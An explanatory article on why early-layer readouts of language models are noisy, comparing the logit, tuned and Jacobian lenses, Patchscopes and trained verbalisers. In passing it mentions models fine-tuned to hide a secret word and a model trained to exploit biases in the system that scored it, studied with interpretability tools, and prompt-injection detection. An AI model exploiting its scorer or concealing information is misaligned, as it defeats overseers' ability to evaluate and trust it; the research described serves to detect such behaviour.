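# Why readouts of early layers in large language models are noisy, and how attribution methods try to fix them

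## What a layer readout is and what early layers hold

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The model processes the text through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models. Each layer passes vectors to the next, which are long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. A layer readout, or lens, translates one of these vectors into a ranked list of words. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, use readouts to watch an answer form before the last layer and to find intermediate results that the model computes but never writes.

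Readouts work fairly well in the middle and late layers, but in roughly the first third of the layers they often return noise. Attribution methods, which trace a model's output back to the internal values that produced it, offer one way to fix these early readouts. However, there may be nothing to fix, because an early layer may not hold anything that a list of words could express.

### From text to a prediction

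A tokenizer splits text such as "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. This example probably becomes eight tokens, one per word. The model then looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each token. In Llama 2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers. At this stage, the vector for "Jordan" is the same whether the text is about the basketball player or the country.

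From there the model keeps one vector per token position and updates it layer by layer. This vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a set of course notes on interpretability, presents the activations as a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer.

Each layer contains two blocks. Attention copies information from earlier positions to the current one, which is how anything about "Michael" reaches the "Jordan" position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and passes its vector through a non-linear function; much of a model's factual knowledge seems to sit in the MLP weights. Neither block overwrites the stream. Both add to it:

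h(l+1) = h(l) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Here h(l) is the activation that enters layer l. In some models the attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, and in others the MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added to it. A normalisation step usually rescales the vector to a standard length before each block reads it, so the block responds more to the vector's direction than to its original length.

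After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each row's dot product with the vector is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. "Basketball" should have the highest probability at the last position, "of".

A readout runs this final step early, on an activation from partway up the stack. The main methods share one form:

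softmax(W_U norm(A h))

The matrix A converts the activation h from its layer's format to the one the unembedding matrix uses, and the methods differ in how they choose A. The logit lens uses the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged. The tuned lens learns A from data and adds a constant vector. The Jacobian lens computes A from the model's derivatives. In Northeastern University's example of a working readout, the top word for "Miles Davis plays the" moves from "thing" to "jazz", then to "horn" for two steps, then to "trumpet".

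The architecture does not guarantee such a result. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on Columbia University's computer science site, explains why what an early layer writes does not simply travel unchanged to the unembedding matrix, even though layers only add to the stream. If someone adds a vector v to the stream at one layer, every later block reads a changed input, passes it through normalisation and the MLP's non-linear function, and writes something different. The final state is therefore neither the old final state plus v nor the old final state plus some simple function of v. A lens has to be tested on its results, and the lower the layer, the more non-linear processing the single matrix A has to approximate.

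### Jacobians, ranks and pass@10

A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in one vector on another. Take a function that turns two numbers, x and y, into two others, xy and x + 3y. At x = 2 and y = 5 its Jacobian is

| | effect of x | effect of y |
|---|---|---|
| on xy | 5 | 2 |
| on x + 3y | 1 | 3 |

If x rises by 0.01, the first output rises by 0.05 and the second by 0.01, as the left column predicts. The predictions are less accurate for larger steps. If x and y both rise by 1, the table predicts that xy will rise by 7, but it rises by 8, from 10 to 18. The table also depends on the starting point. At x = 1 and y = 1, its top row would be 1 and 1. Both limits matter for language models, where the input is an activation of several thousand numbers, the output is the residual stream at the last layer, and the function between them is much more complicated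 than multiplication.

Researchers score a readout by choosing a token that should appear in it and finding that token's rank, which is its place in the list, with rank 1 at the top. Pass@10 is the share of test prompts on which the expected token is in the top ten. If "Mars" or its equivalent makes the top ten on 26 of 40 prompts, pass@10 is 0.65. A random ordering would put the expected token in the top ten about one time in several thousand, so even a low score can be well above chance.

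*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, an Alignment Forum post that proposes one of the repairs, includes the test prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is". To answer, the model has to work out that the planet is Mars, but it never writes the name. "Mars" is an intermediate concept, and the post computes pass@10 for such concepts at each layer. A list passes if "Mars" is anywhere in the top ten, even if every other entry is nonsense. A failure doesn't show whether "Mars" was missing from the activation or only from the list.

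### What the early layers do

The most widely used description of how a model's layers differ by depth comes from *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones and measured the damage. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy on the top next token, and changes to the middle layers did especially little harm. But deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model.

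They propose four stages based on this and several other measurements. Early layers join word pieces and nearby tokens into coherent units, a process called detokenization. The next layers build features, which are properties of the text that later computation can use, such as the sense of "bank" in a sentence. Around the midpoint, the model begins to form predictions of the next token, and the last layers sharpen those predictions by suppressing irrelevant information. The stages have soft boundaries and are still a hypothesis, based on models of at most 6.9 billion parameters and on averages over many tokens, which can hide differences between kinds of token.

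In that study, Lad and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take an activation as input, to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers and peaked near the middle. Over the same early and middle layers, the logit lens gave high-entropy output, with probability spread over many tokens. So a layer can contain usable information about meaning even when a readout of that layer shows nothing definite.

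Detokenization itself is now understood in some detail. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took English words that are normally a single token, forced the tokenizer to split them ("table" into "ta" and "ble"), and checked whether the vector at the last piece came to resemble the vector for the intact word. They located the process by activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run and measures what changes downstream. In Llama 2-7B most of the work on two-piece words happens in the second layer, in two steps:

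- Attention brings a signal from the first piece to the last. When two split words differed only in their first piece, copying the attention output from the successful run into the failed one closed 53% of the gap between them.
- The MLP combines that signal with the last piece. When the words differed only in their last piece, patching attention closed 1% of the gap and patching the MLP closed 53%.

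The twelve models tested joined word pieces in the first 6–30% of layers, which is most of the region where readouts are worst. The method compares each split word with an intact single-token version, so it leaves out rare words and names that are always split into several tokens.

A model can fail to join the fragments of a word. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model went on to predict "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun a new word such as "draft" or "diet". Until the fragments are joined, the vector at a fragment does not represent the whole word. Some of the odd fragments in early readouts might therefore accurately describe a partly assembled word, but this should not be assumed to explain odd readouts in general.

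"Michael Jordan" poses a similar problem at the level of words, because the model has to combine two of them to identify one person. Attention probably copies "Michael" to the "Jordan" position, and MLP layers then respond to the pair by adding facts about the man, such as basketball and perhaps Chicago. All this can happen at "Jordan", four tokens before the model needs the sport and before the text shows that the sport is relevant. Looking facts up early is useful because attention at any later position can fetch them. As a result, the activation at "Jordan" may contain "basketball" even though the next word is "plays". The layer where "basketball" first shows up depends on the lens.

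### Why one vector holds many signals

By then the vector at "Jordan" has to carry the token's identity, its grammatical role, its link to "Michael", and whatever facts the MLPs have added. Interpretability researchers usually picture each such feature as a direction in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small artificial networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The drawback, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, is that some of these features must overlap, because a space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions.

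In a two-dimensional example, five features point to the corners of a pentagon, an arrangement that the toy networks learn, and only the first feature is active, at strength 1. Measuring along the first direction gives 1, but measuring along either neighbour gives 0.31, although both neighbours are off. This false signal is called interference, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats it as the distortion that comes with extra capacity. The trade-off is worthwhile when features are sparse, with few of them active at once, because a non-linear step can then remove the small false values and keep the large true ones.

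A lens has no such step. Apart from normalisation, it is one linear map followed by a sort, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a result that a single linear map needs a width close to the square of the number of active features to recover every combination of them. Token directions also outnumber dimensions. Llama 2-7B has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. If the token directions were random, which they are not quite, a typical one would overlap with a given activation by about 0.016 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the largest overlap among the 32,000 would be about 0.07. A concept that contributes less than that to the activation would rank below a token that matches by chance. The lens also always returns a top ten, even when the activation doesn't contain ten words' worth of information.

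### Noise, and two explanations for it

The R-lens post gives examples of the "trash tokens" that the Jacobian lens returns in early layers: "euw", "tav", "zinho", a run of asterisks, the Chinese word for "locking", and half of the Chinese word for "awkward". None is visibly related to its prompt. For the logit lens, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes early predictions as diffuse, and *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for non-experts, warns of apparently unrelated continuations.

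The tuned lens's early readouts are mostly common words, but they are also uninformative. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the lens to Pythia-6.9B, an open research model. At the first layer, more than 75% of top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia. At the last layer the figure was 33%, and almost 80% of those early top-ranked tokens had been replaced. Gupta and colleagues interpret the common words as the model's own statistical guesses, made before it has information from context. I would expect similar output from any map trained to match the final prediction from little information, since frequent words are then the most likely to be right. Under either interpretation, "the" at the "Jordan" position is no more informative about basketball than "zinho".

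A bad list alone doesn't show whether the lens or the layer is the problem. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 Anthropic paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, reports that the lens's readouts are largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, and offers two explanations. The lens may break down there and fail to decode content that is present, or the early residual stream may carry "no linearly accessible and causally relevant verbalizable content", meaning no content that a matrix could extract, that affects what the model does, and that a word could name.

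The qualifiers in the second explanation matter because a probe that detects basketball players at layer 3 would show that the information is linearly accessible, but not that the model uses it. To support the first explanation fully, researchers would have to find a better matrix A that moves "basketball" up the list at an early layer, and then show that removing the corresponding direction from the activation harms the answer. Failure to find such a matrix would support the second explanation only weakly, because an untried one might still work.

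Both explanations could also be right, at different depths. At the embedding for "Jordan", the model cannot have looked up the basketball player yet, because information from "Michael" has not reached that position, so a lens that doesn't show him is not making an error. A few layers later, attention has combined the two names and the MLPs may have begun adding facts about him, but the Jacobian lens can still return asterisks.

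## Reading a layer through the output matrix, a trained map or the model's own words

The logit lens looks for "basketball" at an early layer by treating that layer as if it were the last. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix directly to the activation, with the identity matrix as A, so it needs no training and takes less compute than the other methods.

### The logit lens on GPT-2

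*interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, introduced the lens and applied it to a 48-layer version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The post used part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract as test text and plotted the top token at every position for every second layer. The top tokens at very early layers were often nonsense. Later ones had the right part of speech or register, and somewhere in the middle layers a decent guess at the next token appeared, which later layers refined. Some positions skipped one of these phases.

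The wrong guesses were often sensible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut" the lens gave "oreceptor" before it settled on "oregressive". After "model with 175" it gave "million" and then a comma, which was the model's final prediction. The abstract continues with "billion", but the lens follows the model's prediction even when it is wrong. Nobody could explain the early-layer token "Garland" this way.

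GPT-2's readouts almost never looked like the input. After a single layer they were already closer to the final output than to the input token, and nostalgebraist first concluded that the model discards its input immediately. Commenters suggested comparing each layer with the input directly, and the new plots weakened that conclusion, because the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of a vocabulary of 50,257. The word "plasma" kept an especially high rank. When the text later repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the lens showed "plasma" as the next word only in the last few layers. That readout may have been accurate, since attention can fetch a word from an earlier position at a late layer, and until it does, the word is not in the activation the lens is applied to.

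It is a little surprising that the logit lens works, because a model could make exactly the same predictions as GPT-2 while rotating its vectors at every layer, which would make its logit-lens readouts meaningless. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so keeping the same coordinates is easier than changing them, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. These reasons suggest that neighbouring layers use similar coordinates, but they don't guarantee that layers as far apart as 3 and 48 do.

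### Failures on other models

The logit lens worked less well on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tried it on several open model families. On GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32, even in a modified form that first ran the activation through the model's last layer. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token itself. At the "Jordan" position, the top token would then be "Jordan", which is coherent but tells the reader nothing new. The opposite happened on GPT-2, so the same procedure extracts different kinds of information from different models.

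Belrose and colleagues also measured bias. For each vocabulary token, they averaged the probability that the lens assigned it over a large body of text, and compared this with the average from the model's final layer. An unbiased lens would give matching averages. They measured the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a reference distribution p and an approximation q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log₂ [p(v) / q(v)]

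summed over all tokens v. It is zero when the two agree. For GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means that the lens gave tokens, on a geometric average weighted by how often the model predicts them, between a sixteenth and a thirty-second of the probability they should have had. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size from one family, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

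Bias this large undermines the natural way to use the lens, which is to read changes in probability from layer to layer as updates to the model's prediction. If the lens gives "the" too little probability at every layer but the last few, a late rise in that probability may only mean that the bias has shrunk.

The model's real output is W_U norm(h + u), where h is the current layer's hidden state and u is the sum of everything the remaining layers will add. The logit lens sets u to zero, which accounts for part of the noise. If the later layers add roughly the same vector whatever the text, the unembedding matrix was trained with that vector present, so omitting it shifts every readout the same way. Adding the constant back would correct this shift, but not a change of coordinates between layers.

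### Representational drift

Take a toy model with two tokens and two coordinates. The unembedding matrix gives "Paris" the first coordinate as its score and "the" the second. Suppose that an early layer stores the same two quantities in the opposite order, and that its activation is (0.2, 2.0). The 2.0 is the evidence for Paris, but the logit lens credits it to "the":

| | score for "Paris" | score for "the" | probability of "Paris" |
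|---|---|---|---|
| read directly | 0.2 | 2.0 | e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + e^2.0) ≈ 14% |
| read after undoing the swap | 2.0 | 0.2 | e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.2) ≈ 86% |

Both rows contain the same information, and the matrix A that undoes the swap has zeros on its diagonal and ones off it. But we can't tell from the activation alone whether a swap took place, so choosing A requires evidence from outside the activation. If the early layer had used the normal order and (0.2, 2.0) meant "the", the same A would produce a confident but wrong "Paris".

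Representational drift is this kind of change spread over many layers and thousands of coordinates. Belrose and colleagues looked for it in Pythia 12B by comparing layers' covariance matrices, which record how the coordinates vary together across text. Two coordinates with very high variance, which first appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison. After these were removed, similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew. In many cases the final layer also differed sharply from the layers just before it, which is a problem for a lens that reads every layer in the final layer's format.

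Covariance is indirect evidence, since it would also change if later layers added new content and left the old content in place. A more direct test is to fit a correcting map to one layer and use it on another. Performance dropped only slightly between neighbouring layers, and the drop grew as the layers' covariances became less similar (rank correlation −0.78). Maps fitted to layers above the point where the two outlier coordinates appear did worse on the layers below it than maps fitted below did on the layers above, so a later layer's correction can't simply be reused on an early layer.

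### The tuned lens

The tuned lens learns both repairs, the constant and the change of coordinates, separately for each layer l:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h + b_l))

A_l is a square matrix and b_l a vector. A matrix plus a constant is called an affine map. The model itself stays frozen, and training adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise

average over text of KL(final output ‖ tuned lens output)

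The map is trained to match the model's own final distribution rather than the actual next word. A map trained on the actual next word could improve its predictions by learning facts about language that the model has not learned.

Belrose and colleagues initialized each layer's matrix A_l to the identity, so training began from the logit lens. They trained for 250 steps on about 66 million tokens in total. Training a full set of maps took under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs. They kept the model's own unembedding matrix because learning a new one for each layer needed more training and often gave worse results.

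The two lenses were compared by perplexity, which measures how poorly a distribution predicts the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the same uncertainty as an even choice among 20 tokens. For the Pythia models and the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity curves varied less between models. Its predictions also tended to improve steadily with depth. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced plausible words at layers where the logit lens had produced none, and its bias was much smaller.

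That comparison is a weak test for early layers. A lens that ignored the activation and always returned the average frequency of each token would also beat a garbled readout on perplexity, and it would have no bias. The common words that Gupta and colleagues found at Pythia's first layer look much like the output of such a lens.

### Does the model use what the tuned lens reads?

A trained map can latch on to features that happen to correlate with the output but play no part in producing it. Belrose and colleagues tested for this with a procedure called causal basis extraction. It starts by measuring the influence of a direction v on the lens:

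influence(v) = average over activations of KL(lens(h) ‖ lens(h with v erased))

To erase v, they replaced the activation's component along v with its average value over a dataset. Setting it to zero would be cruder, because a component that is always large may serve as a constant, and zeroing it can break the computation even if it carries no information. The procedure then

1. searches for the direction with the greatest influence on the lens,
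2. searches for the most influential direction perpendicular to the first, and carries on in this way until it has a full list, and
3. erases each direction from the model's real activations and measures how far the model's own output moves.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. This answers the worry about spurious features at that layer, but layer 18 is three-quarters of the way up the 24-layer model. A companion test on Pythia 160M checked whether intervening on the lens's ten most influential directions pushed the lens and the model the same way. The tuned lens did somewhat better than the logit lens at every layer, but agreement was weaker in earlier layers for both.

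The result also concerns influence on the next-token prediction, and a direction can strongly affect that prediction without corresponding to anything the model computed along the way.

### The skipping-ahead objection

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that a map trained to match the final prediction will report that prediction and hide intermediate concepts. Suppose the model is about to answer "red" and an early activation contains "Mars". The final distribution gives "Mars" almost no probability. If the tuned lens put half of its probability on "Mars", it would have to halve the probability of everything else, which would raise its loss at that position by one bit. Training therefore pushes the map to leave "Mars" out, however clearly the activation represents it.

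The paper compares the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses on the same six prompts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, with layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth. On a prompt where the intermediate concept was "Mars" and the answer was "red", the logit lens showed "Mars" in the upper layers but gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward, so someone reading only its top entries would have concluded that the model had the answer before it had identified the planet. Intermediate concepts sometimes appeared further down the tuned lens's lists, where someone who already suspected "Mars" could have found it. On a prompt containing the sequence of a fluorescent protein, the tuned lens predicted the next letter of the sequence, and on a poem it predicted whitespace.

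It may not have had the answer at layer 38 either. The paper's explanation is that the tuned lens picks up early signals of what kind of token is coming, here a colour, and returns the most likely token of that kind. "Red" is a common colour, so the lens could return it before the model has computed the answer. A prompt with the same structure but a less predictable answer would help distinguish a computed answer from a good guess.

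The pattern held in a larger comparison on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, where the tuned lens recovered fewer of these concepts than the logit lens. On two sets, word associations and poetry, it recovered almost none. In both sets, the readout was taken at a full stop or a newline, where the next token carries little information about the content.

The paper's "template lens" is built without a trained loss. It finds a direction for a word by averaging activations from passages that are about to continue with that word, subtracting the average for other words, and correcting for how activations normally vary. It can represent "photosynthesis", which a single-token lens can't. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes jumped to the answer in early layers. So the problem seems to come from fitting a readout to what the model is about to say, and changing the tuned lens's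 optimiser or training data probably wouldn't fix it.

In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix had hardly moved from the identity. When the researchers removed the constant b, the tuned lens's readouts became almost the same as the logit lens's. Its advantage at those depths therefore came almost entirely from b, which is the same for every input. This explains how a lens can improve its perplexity in early layers without reading them any better.

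This counts against the idea that drift explains early noise, because early layers should then need the largest correction, and A_l supplied almost none. Still, it isn't strong evidence that the early layers are empty. A change of coordinates lowers the training loss only if it improves the prediction at the same position. At "Jordan" the next word is "plays", and finding "basketball" in the activation would hardly help to predict it, so the tuned lens wasn't trained to find it.

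In the same comparison, the tuned lens was still the best of the three at predicting the model's output at every depth. It was trained for that task, which is different from finding "Mars".

### Letting the model describe the activation

A list of tokens is a poor way to express a description such as "the wife of the Prince of Wales". In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) let the model write the description instead. Their method runs the original text and saves an activation. It then runs a second prompt that contains a placeholder, replaces the placeholder's activation with the saved one at a chosen layer, and lets the model continue. The second prompt determines what kind of information comes out. "The largest city in x" is meant to get one fact about whatever replaces x, while a list of names with short descriptions, ending in x, is meant to get a description.

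In their first experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt that repeats tokens, "tok1 → tok1; tok2 → tok2" and so on, to recover the model's next-token prediction. They compared it with the logit lens and a tuned lens on four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. From layer 10 up, the repetition prompt beat both. In the first ten layers, all three methods did badly, with the repetition prompt level with the logit lens and the tuned lens slightly ahead. The researchers expected this because in those layers the model is still combining the input tokens and has little information for predicting the next one.

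To find out what the early layers encode about the input, they gave Vicuna 13B, a 40-layer model, the text "Diana, Princess of Wales", took the activation at "Wales", and inserted it into the description prompt at the same layer.

| Layer | What the model described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | a country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | a country in Europe |
| 4 | a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort |
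| 5 | the title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles |

The activation at "Wales" appears to take in words from further and further back. For 200 popular and 200 obscure entities, the overlap between the generated descriptions and Wikipedia's rose over the first five layers and then slowly declined. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the decline is partly an artefact. When the activation is inserted at a later layer, the placeholder it replaces has already left traces in the layers below, and the model can attend to them while it writes. Descriptions of obscure entities were much worse throughout.

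These 2024 results come from models that are now old, but they are the best evidence here that early layers contain something a person could put into words. By layer 6 of 40, well inside the noisy region, the activation at "Wales" was enough for the model to produce Diana's name. An early layer can therefore hold usable content that a single matrix does not reveal.

After the insertion, the model's remaining layers still run. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that these layers can add information that the activation did not contain, although they can't bring in anything more from the original text. At an early layer, almost the whole model comes after the insertion. Suppose the activation at "Jordan" has combined the two names but no MLP has yet looked up the sport. If that activation were inserted into "The sport played by x", the later layers would look up the sport and the model would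 output "basketball". This would be correct about Jordan, even though the activation did not yet contain the sport. Patchscopes therefore show what the model can work out from an activation, which may be considerably more than the activation contains.

### Trained verbalisers and early layers

Later methods train a model to do the describing. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about activations. The prompt gives the layer number, a row of placeholders and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, rescaled to match its length:

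h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracles were trained on about a million examples, with questions about hidden instructions, simple yes-or-no properties of a text, and the words just before or after the chosen tokens. They could then recover information that was not in the input. In one test, models were fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. An oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

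Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's depth and ran their main tests at 50%, so the oracles were not trained to read the earliest layers. If an oracle gave poor answers about those layers, the reason could be that they contain less information, or only that the oracle was not trained on similar activations. A fair test would include early layers in the training data. This need not take much compute, since training the oracle for Qwen3-8B took the equivalent of ten hours on one H100 GPU.

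Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are trained without questions or labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Text that allows a better reconstruction earns a higher reward. After training, the pairs recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

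Each autoencoder covers one layer, normally in the middle or later part of the model, and the choice of layer greatly affects its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. The output of an autoencoder just below the midpoint explicitly mentioned those biases. The output of one trained two-thirds of the way up named individual habits of the model but not the idea that connected them.

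*Exploring generalization in NLAs*, a LessWrong post, applied an autoencoder trained on middle layers to layers across the network. For the same texts, it compared the activations rebuilt from different layers' descriptions. Reconstructions from neighbouring middle layers partly matched, but those from early layers and from layer 27, near the output, had almost nothing in common with the middle ones. Layer 27 has plenty of processed information, so a mismatch alone doesn't show that a layer lacks it. This looks like drift again, even though the autoencoder is much more flexible than a matrix.

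More flexible methods can also produce more false details. The autoencoders' descriptions include some that fit the general theme, such as a historical source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in themes than in specifics, especially themes that recur at neighbouring tokens. They found question-answering oracles harder to check, because the question already contains clues to a plausible answer, and simple rewording moved the oracles' scores by around ten percentage points. For early layers, where nobody knows the right answer in advance, a fluent paragraph may be more misleading than obviously meaningless output such as a row of asterisks.

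### Which method to use

The logit lens is a sensible first method to try on any model if its readouts in the upper half of the layers make sense, but it is a poor choice for GPT-Neo, BLOOM or OPT. It takes almost no compute, and its readouts can't include concepts made up to please the reader. It finds intermediate concepts better than the tuned lens does. In *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2*, a LessWrong post, it also beat the newer Jacobian lens at all eleven GPT-2 layers tested.

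The tuned lens suits questions about the prediction itself, such as how early a model settles on its answer. Belrose and colleagues also used it to detect prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the input. Changes in the predictions across layers separated attacked prompts from normal ones perfectly or nearly perfectly on five of nine tasks. A simpler detector that used only the middle layer's activations, without the lens, did about as well. In early layers, feeding the tuned lens an average activation is a useful control. If the top ten words barely change, they came from the constant.

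A Patchscope is the best of these methods for finding out which person or thing the model has identified so far, particularly in early layers. It needs no training, and its output can be longer than one token. Comparing several layers under the same prompt is safer than trusting a single description. Oracles and autoencoders are better suited to the middle layers, as a source of hypotheses to check by other means. Autoencoders also take a lot of compute to train. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement-learning stage alone took a day and a half on sixteen H100 GPUs.

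At some low layers, the logit lens can't read "Mars". The tuned lens tends to hide it, and a Patchscope might work it out afresh instead of reading it from the layer. Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens to address this. It chooses A by measuring how activations at a layer affect what the model writes later.

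## The Jacobian lens, which reads an activation by its average effect on later output

The matrix A of the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, records how the last layer responds, on average, when an activation changes slightly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic define it for each layer l as

J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

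The average is over about 1,000 texts, source positions t in each text, and every position t′ from t onward. Here h_l(t) is the residual stream at layer l and position t, and h_final(t′) is the residual stream at the last layer and position t′. Each derivative is a Jacobian like the two-by-two table in the first section, but with d rows and d columns, where d is the number of entries in an activation.

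The readout has the same form as the other lenses:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(l) h))

The top tokens are those that the activation would, on average across many contexts, make the model more likely to write, now or later in the text. The product W_U J(l) has one row per vocabulary token, and each row is a direction at layer l, called the J-lens vector for that token. Apart from normalisation, the score for "Mars" is the dot product of the activation with the "Mars" vector.

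### Fitting the lens

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, starts from a single number at the output and finds its derivative with respect to every activation below. One backward pass therefore yields one row of the Jacobian, and the fitting procedure goes row by row:

1. Run a text of 128 tokens through the model and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
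2. Take coordinate i of the final residual stream, add up its values at all positions, and backpropagate from this sum. Attention only looks backwards, so changing the activation at t can't affect earlier positions, and the sum includes only effects at t and later.
3. Average the resulting gradients over the source positions. This gives row i of the text's matrix, for all layers at once.
4. Repeat for all d coordinates.
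5. Average the matrices over all the texts.

With d = 4,096 and 1,000 texts, this comes to about 4.1 million backward passes. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a LessWrong post about the engineering of the lens, batched eight coordinates at a time, which would reduce this to 512,000 larger passes. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters and d = 1,024, fitting the lens on 100 texts took 40 minutes on one L4 GPU. At that rate, 1,000 texts would take between six and seven hours.

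The lens can be computed with fewer backward passes. Llama-3.1-8B's activations also have 4,096 coordinates, but its lens in *jspace-lenses*, a set of ready-made lenses on Hugging Face, was estimated from 1,000 texts with only 32 random projections. Each backward pass then starts from a random mixture of all the coordinates instead of a single one. This makes the estimate noisier, but reduces the total to 32,000 passes if the 32 projections are per text.

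The simplest way to save computation is to fit the lens on fewer texts. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a lens fitted on ten texts already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and that more texts improved it only modestly. According to *jacobian-lens*, the guide to Anthropic's reference code, about 100 texts give a usable lens. Early layers need more texts to reach the same precision. In the GPT-2 medium experiment, the sampling error shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of texts, and layer 4 had about four times the error of layer 20, so it would need roughly sixteen times as many texts to be equally precise. More texts can't remove the error that comes from replacing twenty non-linear layers with one matrix.

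The paper's formula averages over the later positions t′, whereas the reference code sums over them and averages only over t. For texts of equal length, this may make no difference. If the formula's average gives every pair of positions equal weight, it equals the code's result divided by a constant (64.5 for 128 tokens), which the readout's normalisation cancels. But averaging over t′ separately for each t would change the result. The code gives early source positions much more weight than that calculation would, because in a 128-token text a position near the start has more than a hundred later positions and one near the end has only a few.

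Implementations also differ in which token positions they exclude. The first tokens of a text often receive a lot of attention regardless of what they are, and their activations can be unusually large. The GPT-2 medium lens excluded the first 16 positions for this reason. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* compared excluding 0, 16 and 32 positions, and found that the choice improved the median rank in early layers by up to a factor of 20. But excluding the first several tokens brought no meaningful improvement for Sonnet 4.5.

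Mistakes in these details are hard to notice. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* took several attempts to match a published lens, and every wrong version gave plausible numbers. The matching version left out the first 4 positions (not 16) and the last one, and it measured the effect on the second-to-last layer. Taking the residual stream before a block instead of after it produced a matrix with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the correct one, close enough for the difference to be mistaken for sampling noise. Strange words from an early layer may come from this kind of error, which is worth ruling out before drawing conclusions about the model.

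### Why the lens averages over texts and later positions

A Jacobian from a single text reflects both the model's general tendency to output a word when a concept is present and how the model uses the concept in that text. Suppose that slightly strengthening the concept of Mars always raises the score of the word "Mars" by 0.3. In each of ten texts it also raises a different word by 0.9, such as "red" in a question about colour or "war" in a passage on Roman gods. Any one of these Jacobians would rank "Mars" second. Their average ranks it first, because "Mars" stays at 0.3 and each of the other words drops to 0.09.

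Averaging also gives one fixed matrix per layer, which a researcher can apply to any text with one extra multiplication. Many attribution methods instead compute a new Jacobian for each input. They describe that input more accurately, but they measure contributions to a particular output and don't provide a general translation of the layer into words.

Later positions matter because a concept often affects the text well after the position that holds it. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model doesn't have to predict "basketball" until "of", four tokens after "Jordan". The derivative of the output at "of" with respect to the activation at "Jordan" can capture this delayed effect, which a derivative covering only the "Jordan" position would miss.

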